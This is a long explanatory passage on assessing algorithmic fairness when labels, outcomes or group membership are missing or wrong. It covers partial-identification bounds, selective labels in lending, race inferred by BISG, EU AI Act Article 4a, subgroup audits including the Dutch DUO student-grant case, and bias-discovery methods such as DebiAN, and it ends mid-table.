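Bounds are guaranteed to contain the true value only if their assumptions are true. Fawkes and colleagues recalculated the COMPAS bounds under different assumptions to show how much the bounds depend on them. The ranges changed shape when they assumed that all the errors were false convictions instead of uncaught offences. When they assumed that a defendant's features had no direct effect on whether the record was wrong, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value.

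In the running example, that last assumption means that $k$ is 80. If it were false, the reader would see a true positive rate of exactly 80% for group B, even though the data only narrow the rate to a 20-point range.

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, add enough assumptions to get a single answer. They want to recover the decision each person deserved from records of decisions that may have been unfair. They assume that the deserved decision doesn't depend on race once relevant characteristics are taken into account, and that unfairness can only hurt the disadvantaged group and only help the advantaged one. They also need an extra variable that helps predict the deserved decision but doesn't affect how unfair the employer is.

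Suppose employers call back 45% of high-quality and 30% of low-quality résumés with Black-sounding names, and 64% and 46% of those with white-sounding names. If discrimination against Black-sounding names removes the same share of deserved callbacks at both levels of quality, the deserved callback rates must be in the ratio 45 to 30. If favouritism toward white-sounding names removes the same share of deserved rejections at both levels, the deserved rejection rates must be in the ratio of the observed ones, 36 to 54. Only deserved callback rates of 60% for high-quality résumés and 40% for low-quality ones fit both conditions.

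Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which researchers had sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. They estimated that 1.6% of the employers' decisions differed from the deserved ones (95% interval 0.9% to 2.4%). Most of the unfairness was discrimination against applicants with Black-sounding names, which was particularly common for sales representative jobs. Their extra variable was the researchers' classification of each résumé as high or low quality. Employers never saw this classification, but they did see the additional skills and experience on the high-quality résumés, which might have affected how they discriminated.

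They also simulated what happens when an assumption fails. When all the assumptions held, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. They then gave unfairness a 10% probability of going in the direction they had assumed was impossible. The intervals then contained the true value only 85% of the time with 2,000 records and 84% with 4,000. More data didn't help, because it narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

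Data can sometimes show that such assumptions are false. The assumptions here, for example, imply that callback rates at each level of quality are at least as high for white-sounding names as for Black-sounding names. But data that fit this pattern may still come from a process that violates the assumptions.

### Outcomes that exist only for some people

With selective labels, outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of bail in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them, and judges do not release a random sample of defendants.

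The same thing happens in lending. Suppose a bank's records contain the following information about 1,000 applicants from group B, and the bank wants to evaluate a model that would select 440 of them:

| | Model selects | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers approved, borrower repaid | 280 | 60 |
| Loan officers approved, borrower defaulted | 60 | 100 |
| Loan officers rejected, outcome unknown | 100 | 400 |

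Among the people whom the officers approved, the model selects 280 of the 340 who repaid, a true positive rate of 82%. For all 1,000 applicants, the rate could be as low as 38% if the 400 people whom both the officers and the model rejected would all have repaid, and the 100 whom only the officers rejected would all have defaulted. If instead the 400 would all have defaulted and the 100 would all have repaid, the rate would be 86%.

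The bank can say more about whether the model is more accurate than its loan officers. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that this comparison is easy where the model is stricter than the officers, because the bank knows whether those borrowers repaid. In the example, the model rejects 160 people whom the officers approved. It avoids 100 defaults and loses 60 good borrowers, so it makes 40 fewer errors. The 400 people whom both reject don't affect the comparison. The bank doesn't know whether the 100 people whom only the model would accept would repay. Overall, the model makes somewhere between 140 fewer errors than the officers, if all 100 would repay, and 60 more, if all would default. The more people only the model would accept, the wider this range is.

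The two kinds of mistake also harm different parties. When the bank lends to someone who defaults, it loses money and has a record of the loss, but when it rejects someone who would have repaid, the applicant is harmed and the mistake never appears in the data. D'Amour recommends stating explicitly how much harm each kind of error does. Lakkaraju and colleagues had proposed comparing decision-makers on how often they accept and on what share of all their cases are acceptances that turn out badly. Neither figure directly counts the rejected applicants who would have repaid.

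Once a lender uses a model to decide who gets a loan, it sees repayment outcomes only for the people it accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that if the lender checks equal opportunity using only those people, it will always find a gap of zero. Everyone in that data was accepted, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups, however many good borrowers the model rejected.

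A lender can instead use a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but that model's errors affect the result too. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the estimated share of qualified people in a group is off by the rejection rate times the average prediction error among the rejected. If the lender rejects 56% of group B and the second model underestimates their repayment rate by ten percentage points, the estimated share of qualified people in group B will be 5.6 percentage points too low.

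### What can be concluded without knowing why outcomes are missing

Some comparisons have a clear answer whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study a question from US employment law. A hiring procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if the employer could have used an alternative that serves its legitimate interests and does less harm. They look for an alternative algorithm that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by the gap in selection rates. The selection rates are known, so only accuracy is uncertain.

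One way to compare an employer's existing algorithm with an alternative when some outcomes are missing is to assume that the existing algorithm was right about everyone whose outcome is unknown. If the alternative is still better under that assumption, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are. For example, suppose that for every 1,000 people in each group, the alternative makes 60 fewer errors among those whose outcomes are known, and the two algorithms disagree about 40 people whose outcomes are unknown. At worst the alternative is wrong about all 40, and it still makes 20 fewer errors. If its gap in selection rates is also no larger, the employer has no reason on these measures to keep the existing algorithm. If the two disagreed about 80 people with unknown outcomes, the alternative might be worse.

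Liu and colleagues prove that if the data show that the existing algorithm is not among the best available, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They also give a formula for the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement. If the method finds no such alternative, the existing algorithm might be among the best available, but the data don't prove it.

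The result applies only to yes-or-no outcomes and to gaps in selection rates, so it doesn't cover equal opportunity. It also requires data that include people with good outcomes and people with bad outcomes for practically every combination of features. A bank that never lends to certain kinds of applicant won't have such data. In October 2026 the authors were still working on the statistical tests for this case and on applications to real data.

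### Are the ranges too wide to be useful?

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to guide a decision. A bank can do little with a true positive rate of between 38% and 86%. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their results for COMPAS. They calculated bounds on its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. The measured AUC for white defendants was 0.69, but with 12% uncaught reoffenders the true value could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84.

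A wide range can still be enough for some decisions, as it was for the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. Where it isn't, the analyst can add assumptions and show what each one does to the result. For the bank's 1,000 applicants:

| Assumption about the people whom loan officers rejected | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38–86% |
| No more likely to repay than approved people to whom the model gives the same decision | 57–86% |
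| Exactly as likely to repay as those people | 63% |

The second assumption is reasonable if the officers had at least some skill at spotting bad borrowers. The third is a simple version of what statisticians call "missing at random". It lets the bank use each approved applicant to represent similar people whom the officers rejected. The officers approved 340 of the 440 people whom the model selects, so each of the 340 counts as about 1.3 people. They approved only 160 of the 560 whom the model rejects, so each of those counts as 3.5. The result is 63%, far below the 82% measured among approved borrowers, so ignoring the rejected applicants gives a different answer from assuming that they resemble the approved ones.

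According to Liu and colleagues, this assumption holds if the earlier decisions were random among people with the same recorded features. It is likely to fail if loan officers relied on impressions from interviews or elsewhere that they didn't write down. A reader who doubts the assumption can reject the 63% and go back to the range of 57% to 86%, which they couldn't do if the bank had reported only the final figure.

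New data can narrow the range with fewer assumptions. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses a randomised trial of two groups of human decision-makers. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applicants to strict or lenient loan officers, and a model would accept 440 of every 1,000 applicants in each group. Of those 440, the strict officers approve 270, of whom 260 repay and 10 default. The lenient officers approve 300, of whom 240 repay and 60 default. Random assignment makes the two groups of applicants alike, so at least 260 of the 440 would repay and at least 60 would default. The outcomes of the other 120 are unknown, compared with 140 if the bank used only the lenient officers' records and 170 if it used only the strict officers'. The method still assumes that who approves a loan doesn't affect whether the applicant repays it.

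## Measuring disparity when group membership is not recorded

A bank that doesn't know its customers' ethnicity can't tell from its repayment records whether it treats ethnic groups equally, even if those records are perfect. Many organisations hold no data on ethnicity, religion or disability. To measure disparities, they have to ask people which group they belong to, find the information in another database, or infer it.

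### Why the data are missing and what organisations use instead

US lenders record the race of mortgage applicants, but they can only invite people applying for credit cards or car loans to state theirs, on the understanding that the answer won't affect the decision (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). US health plans lack this information for most of their members, because it is expensive to collect and because people fear discrimination if they reveal it (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). In the European Union, data protection law treats ethnicity, religion and health as "special categories" and prohibits organisations from processing them unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European employer can check for bias by sex more easily than for bias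 by ethnicity.

A voluntary survey can mislead if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a lender approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. If 80% of B's approved applicants answer the survey but only 40% of its rejected applicants do, B's approval rate among those who answer is 61%. If A's approved and rejected applicants answer equally often, group B would appear to do better than group A. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares how much an audit's results change when group labels are missing with how much they change when a developer only retrains the model from a different random seed, so that readers can tell harm to a group from routine noise.

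Matching each customer to a record in another database avoids this problem, but it requires an identifier that both databases share and a legal basis for the match. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that data held by trusted third parties remains difficult to access in practice.

When race is not recorded, many US organisations infer it from names and addresses. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), takes the share of people with a given surname who belong to a group and multiplies it by the share of that group who live in the person's area. Suppose 20% of people with a surname belong to group B and 80% to group A, while 80% of group B but only 20% of group A live in a particular district. For a person with that surname who lives there, both products are 0.16, so the method gives a 50% probability of belonging to each group. The method assumes that surname and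 address are unrelated within each group.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to support a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. The bank settled for $98 million. The case was controversial, partly because studies of mortgage data had found that using inferred race tends to exaggerate disparities.

### One set of records, three answers

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two districts. It approves 400 in district 1 and 600 in district 2. According to the census, 800 of the 1,000 people in district 1 belong to group B, as do 200 of the 1,000 in district 2. Everyone else belongs to group A. The lender doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to.

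It could treat everybody as a member of the larger group in their district. This is a threshold estimate, because it assigns people to a group once their probability of belonging to it passes a threshold, here 50%. The estimated approval rate is then 40% for group B and 60% for group A, a gap of 20 points.

It could instead count each applicant from district 1 as 0.8 of a person in B and 0.2 of a person in A, and the reverse in district 2. This weighted estimate gives:

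$$\text{B: } \frac{0.8 \times 400 + 0.2 \times 600}{1000} = 44\% \qquad \text{A: } \frac{0.2 \times 400 + 0.8 \times 600}{1000} = 56\%$$

The gap is now 12 points, but the records don't establish this figure either. District 1 has only 200 people from group A, so at least 200 of its 400 approvals went to group B, and all 400 might have. In district 2, group B received between 0 and 200 approvals. Group B therefore received between 200 and 600 approvals in total, a rate of 20% to 60%. Group A received the rest of the 1,000 approvals, a rate of 40% to 80%. The gap (A minus B) lies between −20 and +60 points, so the data don't show which group has the higher approval rate.

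### When the two estimates err, and in which direction

Chen and colleagues worked out what determines the error of each estimate. For the weighted estimate there is only one cause, which is that members of different groups who live in the same area may have different approval rates. With a very large sample, the error in the approval rate of group $u$ is

$$-\frac{E[\text{Cov}(\mathbb{1}(A=u),\, Y \mid Z)]}{P(A=u)}$$

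Here $Y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, $Z$ is the area, and $\mathbb{1}(A=u)$ is 1 for members of group $u$ and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive in areas where the group's members are approved more often than their neighbours, and the weighted estimate is then too low for that group. If one group is approved more often than its neighbours from another, the method counts some of the first group's approvals as the second's and underestimates the gap.

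In the two-district example, suppose A's approval rate is $d$ percentage points higher than B's within each district. The true gap is then $12 + 0.64d$. The lender's records are the same in every row of this table:

| A's lead within each district | True gap | Weighted estimate | Threshold estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 28 | 12 | 20 |
| 10 points | 18 | 12 | 20 |
| None | 12 | 12 | 20 |
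| −25 points (B does better) | −4 | 12 | 20 |

The threshold estimate has the same source of error and a second one, which comes from differences between districts. Members of group B in district 2 tend to do better than those in district 1, because district 2 has a higher approval rate. The threshold method counts the members of B in district 2 as members of group A, which lowers B's average and makes the gap look larger. When A has a small lead within each district, as in the second row, this effect outweighs the first, so the threshold estimate is too high while the weighted estimate is too low.

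Chen and colleagues found this pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. They inferred race from neighbourhood alone, because the public data contain no surnames, and compared the results with the stated race. The threshold method overestimated the gap in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the weighted method underestimated it. Most people lived in neighbourhoods where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. But for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the threshold method could err in either direction, and the weighted method underestimated the gap only slightly.

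Raising the classification threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. The applicants still classified as Black lived in heavily Black neighbourhoods, where Black applicants had lower approval rates than elsewhere, so the overestimate of the disparity grew. The 50% threshold did better only because two errors offset each other by chance, and the researchers warn against expecting this in other settings.

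An analyst who knows the direction of the error can still use the weighted estimate. If there is good evidence that white applicants do better than their Black neighbours, the weighted gap is a lower limit on the true gap. The estimate is exact if approval is unrelated to group among people with the same $Z$. This holds whenever a model makes the decision and $Z$ includes all the features it uses. However, the analyst then needs each group's share among people with every combination of those features, and a census rarely has that much detail.

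Auditors often want to compare people with similar incomes, so they fit a regression that includes income and inferred race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the resulting coefficients mix the effects for different groups, with weights that depend on who gets misclassified. It recommends using such tests as a diagnostic, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

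### What two separate datasets can establish

The range of +60 to −20 points is an example of the bounds that Kallus and colleagues derived. Their setting has two datasets that an analyst cannot match person by person. One holds decisions and proxies, such as address, while the other holds proxies and group membership. If $a_z$ is the approval rate in area $z$ and $s_z$ is group B's share of the people there, then:

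$$\max(0,\; a_z + s_z - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{approved and in B} \mid z) \;\le\; \min(a_z,\; s_z)$$

In district 1, where $a_z = 0.4$ and $s_z = 0.8$, the limits are 0.2 and 0.4, which correspond to the 200 and 400 approvals above. Adding the limits over all areas gives the range for the whole group. Kallus and colleagues proved that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value inside the range is consistent with both datasets.

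Better proxies would narrow the range. If each district had 990 people from one group and 10 from the other, with the same approval rates, the gap would have to be between 18 and 22 points. A proxy that predicts the decision also narrows the range. If the lender rejected everyone in district 1 and approved everyone in district 2, the approval rates would be exactly 20% for B and 80% for A, even if nobody knew anyone's group. Kallus and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, the disparity has a single possible value only if the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcomes.

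They tested the bounds on two datasets that recorded race, which they withheld from part of the data. The first had 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as proxies. All the bounds contained the true gap in approval rates, but they were wide, and none ruled out a gap of zero. Using income as well as county barely narrowed them. With income alone, they also tried assuming that the relationship between race and approval changes only gradually as income rises. The resulting bounds showed that white applicants had either a higher approval rate than Black applicants or about the same rate, but not how large any difference was.

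The second dataset had 4,891 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. A model recommended a high or low weekly dose, and the goal was to compare its true positive rate across racial groups, meaning the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the model recommended one. The proxies for race were current medications and two genes closely related to both race and dose. The genes alone showed that the model had a lower true positive rate for Asian patients than for the others. With both proxies, the data also showed a higher rate for Black patients than for all other patients combined. The comparison between white and Black patients remained unclear.

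The bounds still assume that group shares in the second dataset apply to the people in the first. If the census shows that group B makes up 80% of district 1, but its members apply for loans less often than their neighbours, they make up less than 80% of applicants and the bounds are wrong. *Beyond Internal Data* addresses a related problem and finds that useful fairness estimates are still possible when a company's own data and the public data disagree about characteristics that both record.

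### Correcting a model with inferred groups

A developer might also use the inferred groups to correct a model. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can satisfy demographic parity for inferred groups and still violate it for the true ones. In the two-district example, suppose the lender treats district 1 as group B and district 2 as group A, and changes its model to approve 500 people in each. The inferred groups now have equal approval rates. But the approvals in district 1 could go to all 200 group A members there and 300 members of group B, while all 500 in district 2 go to group A. Group A's true approval rate would then be 70% and group B's 30%.

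*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) derives a limit on how unfair a model can be to the true groups when it satisfies a criterion on noisy group labels. Here, the district mislabels 20% of each group, so each group's true approval rate can differ from its measured rate by up to 20 points. The gap between the groups can therefore reach 40 points, as it does here.

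Wang and colleagues also developed two training methods that guarantee fairness for the true groups. Both use robust optimisation, which requires the classifier to satisfy the fairness constraint under the worst noise consistent with what the developer knows about it. They proved one of the methods converges to the best classifier that meets the constraint. In two case studies, the robust methods gave better fairness guarantees for the true groups than training on the noisy group labels.

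Robust training can reduce accuracy. A classifier that must be fair under every possible assignment of people to groups has to meet a stricter condition than one that must be fair under the correct assignment, so the developer may have to reject accurate classifiers that are in fact fair. If the lender knows only each applicant's district, it would have to approve no more than 100 of the 2,000 applicants, or at least 1,900, to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, however many of them would repay. If the inferred labels were wrong for only 2% of each group, approving half the applicants in each district would guarantee a gap of at most 4 points. Robust training is therefore practical mainly when the group labels are fairly accurate.

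*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) applies the same idea to predicted risks. It uses inferred groups to set an upper limit on how far a model's risk estimates can be from the true probabilities in the real groups, and shows how to reduce the worst case.

### What European law allows

Accurate group labels usually have to come from the people themselves, and collecting them brings developers into conflict with data protection law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and lending, to look for and correct biases in their data. Providers are the companies that develop a system or have it developed. Article 10(5) of the Act, as first adopted in 2024, allowed these providers to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception did not cover providers of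 other systems or deployers, the organisations that use a system. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the exception as part of a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) before it had begun to apply. The replacement, Article 4a, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and extends the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of risk scores that authorities use to decide on permits and licences, which may not be high-risk systems but can still shut groups out of public services. Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

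1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
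6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Bounds could help an organisation meet the first and last conditions. A lender that can only place a gap between −20 and +60 points has good evidence that addresses are not enough to measure it. The fourth condition complicates outside audits, which *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* suggests as an alternative to inferred race. An auditor who needs to see the sensitive data would be another party, so the organisation would have to find a different legal basis or run the calculations itself. Under the fifth condition, a developer who wants to repeat the test later may have to collect the data again.

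As of December 2026, organisations may use sensitive data to look for bias, but the AI Act does not yet require them to look for it. That duty starts for high-risk systems on 2 December 2027 in areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 4a creates no obligation for anyone else to check for bias. The rules on personal data may change again. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that in October EU member states had agreed their position on a separate "data omnibus" that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

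### The privacy objection

The main objection to keeping records of people's ethnicity or illnesses is that the records can leak or their owner can use them to discriminate, and Article 4a allows many more organisations to hold them. The European Commission had proposed to require only that such processing be necessary. In January 2026, as the National Law Review reported, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that it remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the EU's lawmakers restored the stricter test.

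Under the regulation, detecting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. Inferring group membership instead of collecting it also does little to protect privacy. A lender that guesses applicants' ethnicity from their surnames still creates a file on ethnicity, without asking them, and many of its entries will be wrong.

A lender could ask only a random sample of applicants. If it asked 200 of the 2,000 and all of them answered, it could estimate the gap to within about 14 points. An estimate of 12 would mean a gap between −2 and 26 points, compared with −20 to +60 from the districts alone. Asking a sample is also much less intrusive than keeping a permanent record for every customer, and the lender could delete the answers afterwards. But the estimate is reliable only if nearly everyone in the sample answers, and people who fear discrimination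 have a reason not to.

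## Searching for biases nobody has named

The measurements so far compared groups chosen in advance, such as women and men or the residents of two districts. A model can also fail for a group that nobody thought to check, such as older women in rural areas or applicants with unusual careers. An analyst can look for such groups by searching the data for sets of people whom the model treats very differently from everyone else. It is easiest to start with combinations of characteristics already in the records.

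### Combinations of recorded characteristics

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the population is half Black and half white, half male and half female, and race and sex are unrelated. A model selects only Black men and white women, and it selects all of them. It therefore selects 50% of each sex and each race, and would pass separate checks by sex and race. But it rejects every Black woman and every white man. Less extreme versions occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes follow-up experiments from 2019, in which standard corrections such as reweighing often equalised results across the main groups but left substantial gaps between combinations of those groups.

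Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes/no attributes divide people into $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cells. A group can also be defined by only some of the attributes, such as disabled women of any age. Each attribute is then yes, no or ignored, which gives $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$ groups, not counting the group that includes everyone.

Each group also needs enough people. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% in one group and 75% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the analyst needs this many qualified people in each group:

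$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

If the smaller group is compared with everyone else in a very large dataset, about 530 qualified people in that group are enough. The running example has 900 qualified people in total, an average of less than one per cell.

Testing many groups also produces many false alarms. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk by the number of tests, but a stricter test needs more people:

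| Groups tested | Expected false alarms without the correction, if there are no real gaps | Qualified people needed per group with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1,090 |
| 1,024 | 51 | 3,340 |
| 59,048 | 2,952 | 4,620 |

Kearns and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by giving small groups less weight. They multiply the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require the result to stay below a limit $\gamma$:

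$$P(\text{person is in } g) \times |\,\text{rate in } g - \text{overall rate}\,| \le \gamma$$

The sample needed then grows with the number of attributes, not the number of groups. But a 30-point gap in a group that makes up 1% of the population counts the same as a one-point gap in a group that makes up 30%, so a model can pass this audit and still treat a small minority very badly.

They also avoid listing the groups one by one. The auditor trains an ordinary classifier to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If it does better than always guessing the more common decision, its rule describes a group that the model treats differently. In the example above, a rule based only on sex or only on race does no better than chance, but a rule using both predicts every decision. To compare false positive rates, the auditor uses only the people recorded as unqualified.

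Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially as hard as this prediction problem. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to succeed on every dataset, even if the groups are simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary learning methods often work well on real data, but an audit that finds no unfair treatment may still have missed an affected group.

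The same search can guide training. One algorithm looks for the group with the largest violation, another adjusts the classifier to reduce it, and the two alternate. The researchers tried this on the Communities and Crime data with 18 protected attributes. The resulting classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across all groups that a weighted sum of those attributes can define, and they kept some predictive value.

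An audit of this kind requires data that include the protected attributes and, if it compares error rates, correct labels. The auditor must also decide beforehand which kinds of group to check. A search through every possible group would find a violation in any model that makes mistakes, because the people it got wrong form one of those groups.

### Grouping similar people

Where protected attributes are missing, an analyst can group people by the features that the records do contain. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, adapted a method called hierarchical bias-aware clustering:

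1. Set aside some of the records for testing. Put everyone else in one cluster, and choose a metric that has a value for each person, such as whether the model rated them "high risk".
2. Take the cluster in which the metric varies most. For a yes/no metric, this is the cluster whose share of yeses is closest to half.
3. Split it into two sets of similar people. If the features are categories, similarity depends on how many of them two people share.
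4. Keep the split if both parts are above a minimum size. Then return to step 2 with a cluster not yet tried, until no more splits are possible.
5. Assign the people in the test records to the nearest cluster, and check whether the metric differs between each cluster and everyone outside it.

The separate test records matter because the method looks for differences and will find some by chance. In the researchers' simulations without any bias, clusters differed noticeably in the records used to form them, but the differences disappeared in new records. The researchers also added a Bonferroni correction, which kept false alarms at or below 5% but made real differences harder to detect.

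Step 3 uses only people's features, so the method can find badly treated people only if they resemble one another in the recorded features.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a risk score to help decide which students to investigate. It was looking for students who received a grant for living away from their parents but did not live at the address they had given. The score was a simple formula, with no machine learning. It gave points for the student's age and distance from their parents' address, sometimes with a small adjustment, and multiplied them by a factor for the type of education. A 21-year-old living two to five kilometres from their parents got 65 points. The factor of 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational course raised this to 78, above the "high risk" threshold of 60, while the factor of 0.8 for university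 lowered it to 52.

The formula did not include ethnicity, but it disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background, meaning those born outside Europe or with a parent who was. More than 350,000 students received a score. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, which in European law means a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The government announced €61 million in compensation.

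An earlier audit had compared the scores with aggregate figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. Holstege and colleagues wanted to know whether the clustering method would have pointed to the same problem without those figures. They had data on 248,649 students from 2014 and 50,233 from 2019, and analysed the two years separately. For 2014 they left out 34,050 students whom the formula had not rated, for example because the distance to their parents was unknown. The method divided the rest into three clusters:

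| Typical students in the cluster | Number of students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences also appeared in the 20% of records set aside for testing, where 49.5% of students in the cluster with the highest scores were rated high risk, compared with 14.0% of all other students. In 2019, when the grant was no longer open to new university students, the method found two clusters. The formula rated 17% of students in the first cluster and 46% in the second as high risk. An estimated 14% of the first cluster and 36% of the second had a non-European background.

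The clusters therefore match the known disparity, but the tool did not identify migration background. The researchers made that connection afterwards, using the statistics office's figures for each combination of education, age and distance. Without those figures, an auditor would have learned that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, which DUO's scoring table also shows. That finding would have been a good reason to ask who these students were.

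A gap between clusters is also weak evidence of discrimination if the metric is the share of people selected. Any useful model makes different predictions for people with different features, so clusters based on those features will usually differ. The researchers simulated outcomes with the same distribution in every cluster, and an ordinary test still often detected differences in the model's predictions. They suggest a permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes many times to estimate how large the differences would be by chance. They also say that human experts must judge whether a difference is discriminatory.

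The audit could have missed several other problems:

- It used only the formula's own three features, so it could not have revealed a disparity by sex or disability among students with the same education, age and distance.
- The smallest minimum cluster size it tried for 2014 was 5,000 students. It would have absorbed a badly treated group of 2,000 into a larger cluster.
- DUO's staff decided whom to investigate after seeing the risk category. The audit covered the scores, not these decisions.
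- Reviewers had checked whether the grant was justified for only 3,179 students. The researchers therefore compared how often the formula rated students high risk, not how often it was wrong. Because the score influenced who was investigated, these outcomes were also selective labels.

### Training a second network to find the failures

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) presents DebiAN, a method for images, which have no columns such as age or education to cluster. DebiAN trains a second neural network, the discoverer, to divide images into two groups on which an image classifier performs differently.

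1. Take a set of images with the same label, such as bedrooms, and calculate the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer for each.
2. Feed the images to the discoverer, which outputs each one's probability of belonging to group 1 and not group 0.
3. Calculate the classifier's average probability for the correct answer in each group, $\bar{P}_1$ and $\bar{P}_0$, weighting each image by its probability of belonging to the group.
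4. Adjust the discoverer to reduce the loss $-\log|\bar{P}_1 - \bar{P}_0|$, which is smallest when the averages are furthest apart. A penalty stops it from putting every image in the same group.
5. Train the classifier with extra weight on images from the group where it does worse, then repeat all the steps.

Suppose the classifier gives four bedroom photos probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the photos are split into two groups that each contain a 0.9 and a 0.5, both groups average 0.7 and the gap is zero. If the two 0.9 photos are in one group and the two 0.5 photos are in the other, the gap is 0.4. The discoverer receives only the images, so it has to learn this second split from something visible in them.

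The method revealed unexpected patterns. A bedroom classifier did worse on rooms with twin beds, and a restaurant classifier did worse on outdoor restaurants. A gender classifier was less confident about women when less of their hair was visible. The discoverer did not provide names for these features, so the researchers identified them by looking at the two groups of images and at maps of the areas that most affected its output.

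DebiAN only partly corrected the classifier. In a test on photos of celebrities, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, which was correlated with gender in the training data. DebiAN raised accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour from 37.9% to 52.9%. In another test, the classifier had to recognise handwritten digits on a background with two colours, both of which usually matched the digit during training. On images where neither colour matched, DebiAN raised accuracy from 5.2% to only 16.0%.

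The penalty in step 4 favours groups of similar size. The authors acknowledge that this can make it harder to find the right division when one group is much smaller. DebiAN also measures performance against the recorded labels, so wrong labels can prevent it from detecting a bias, as they can with any fairness metric that uses them.

Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) later questioned whether one division into two groups was enough. In *Partition-and-Debias*, they argue that DebiAN can in theory remove only one dominant bias. They found that 43.75% of the celebrity photos labelled young were also labelled female, attractive and wearing lipstick, so a model that guesses age could rely on any of the three. Their method looks for biases at four depths of the network, because texture tends to be easiest to detect in the early layers, and position and size in the later ones. More recent work, such as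 *SPELUNKA* (2026), searches for biases in models that handle both images and text.

### Why the data cannot show which features to trust

A developer who discovers that a model relies on some feature still has to decide whether it should. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, in general, developers cannot decide this from the data alone. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the outcome, because its relationship with the outcome then stays the same in every setting. A feature is spurious if that relationship can change between settings, so a model that relies on it may fail when the setting changes.

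The proof starts from two situations that produce identical data. For example, a bank might have two branches that each supply half of the records, but nobody noted which record came from which branch. The two features are whether a borrower has a steady income and whether they own a home. A feature "matches" the outcome if the answer is yes and the borrower repaid, or no and the borrower defaulted.

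| | Match in branch 1 | Match in branch 2 | Match in the pooled records |
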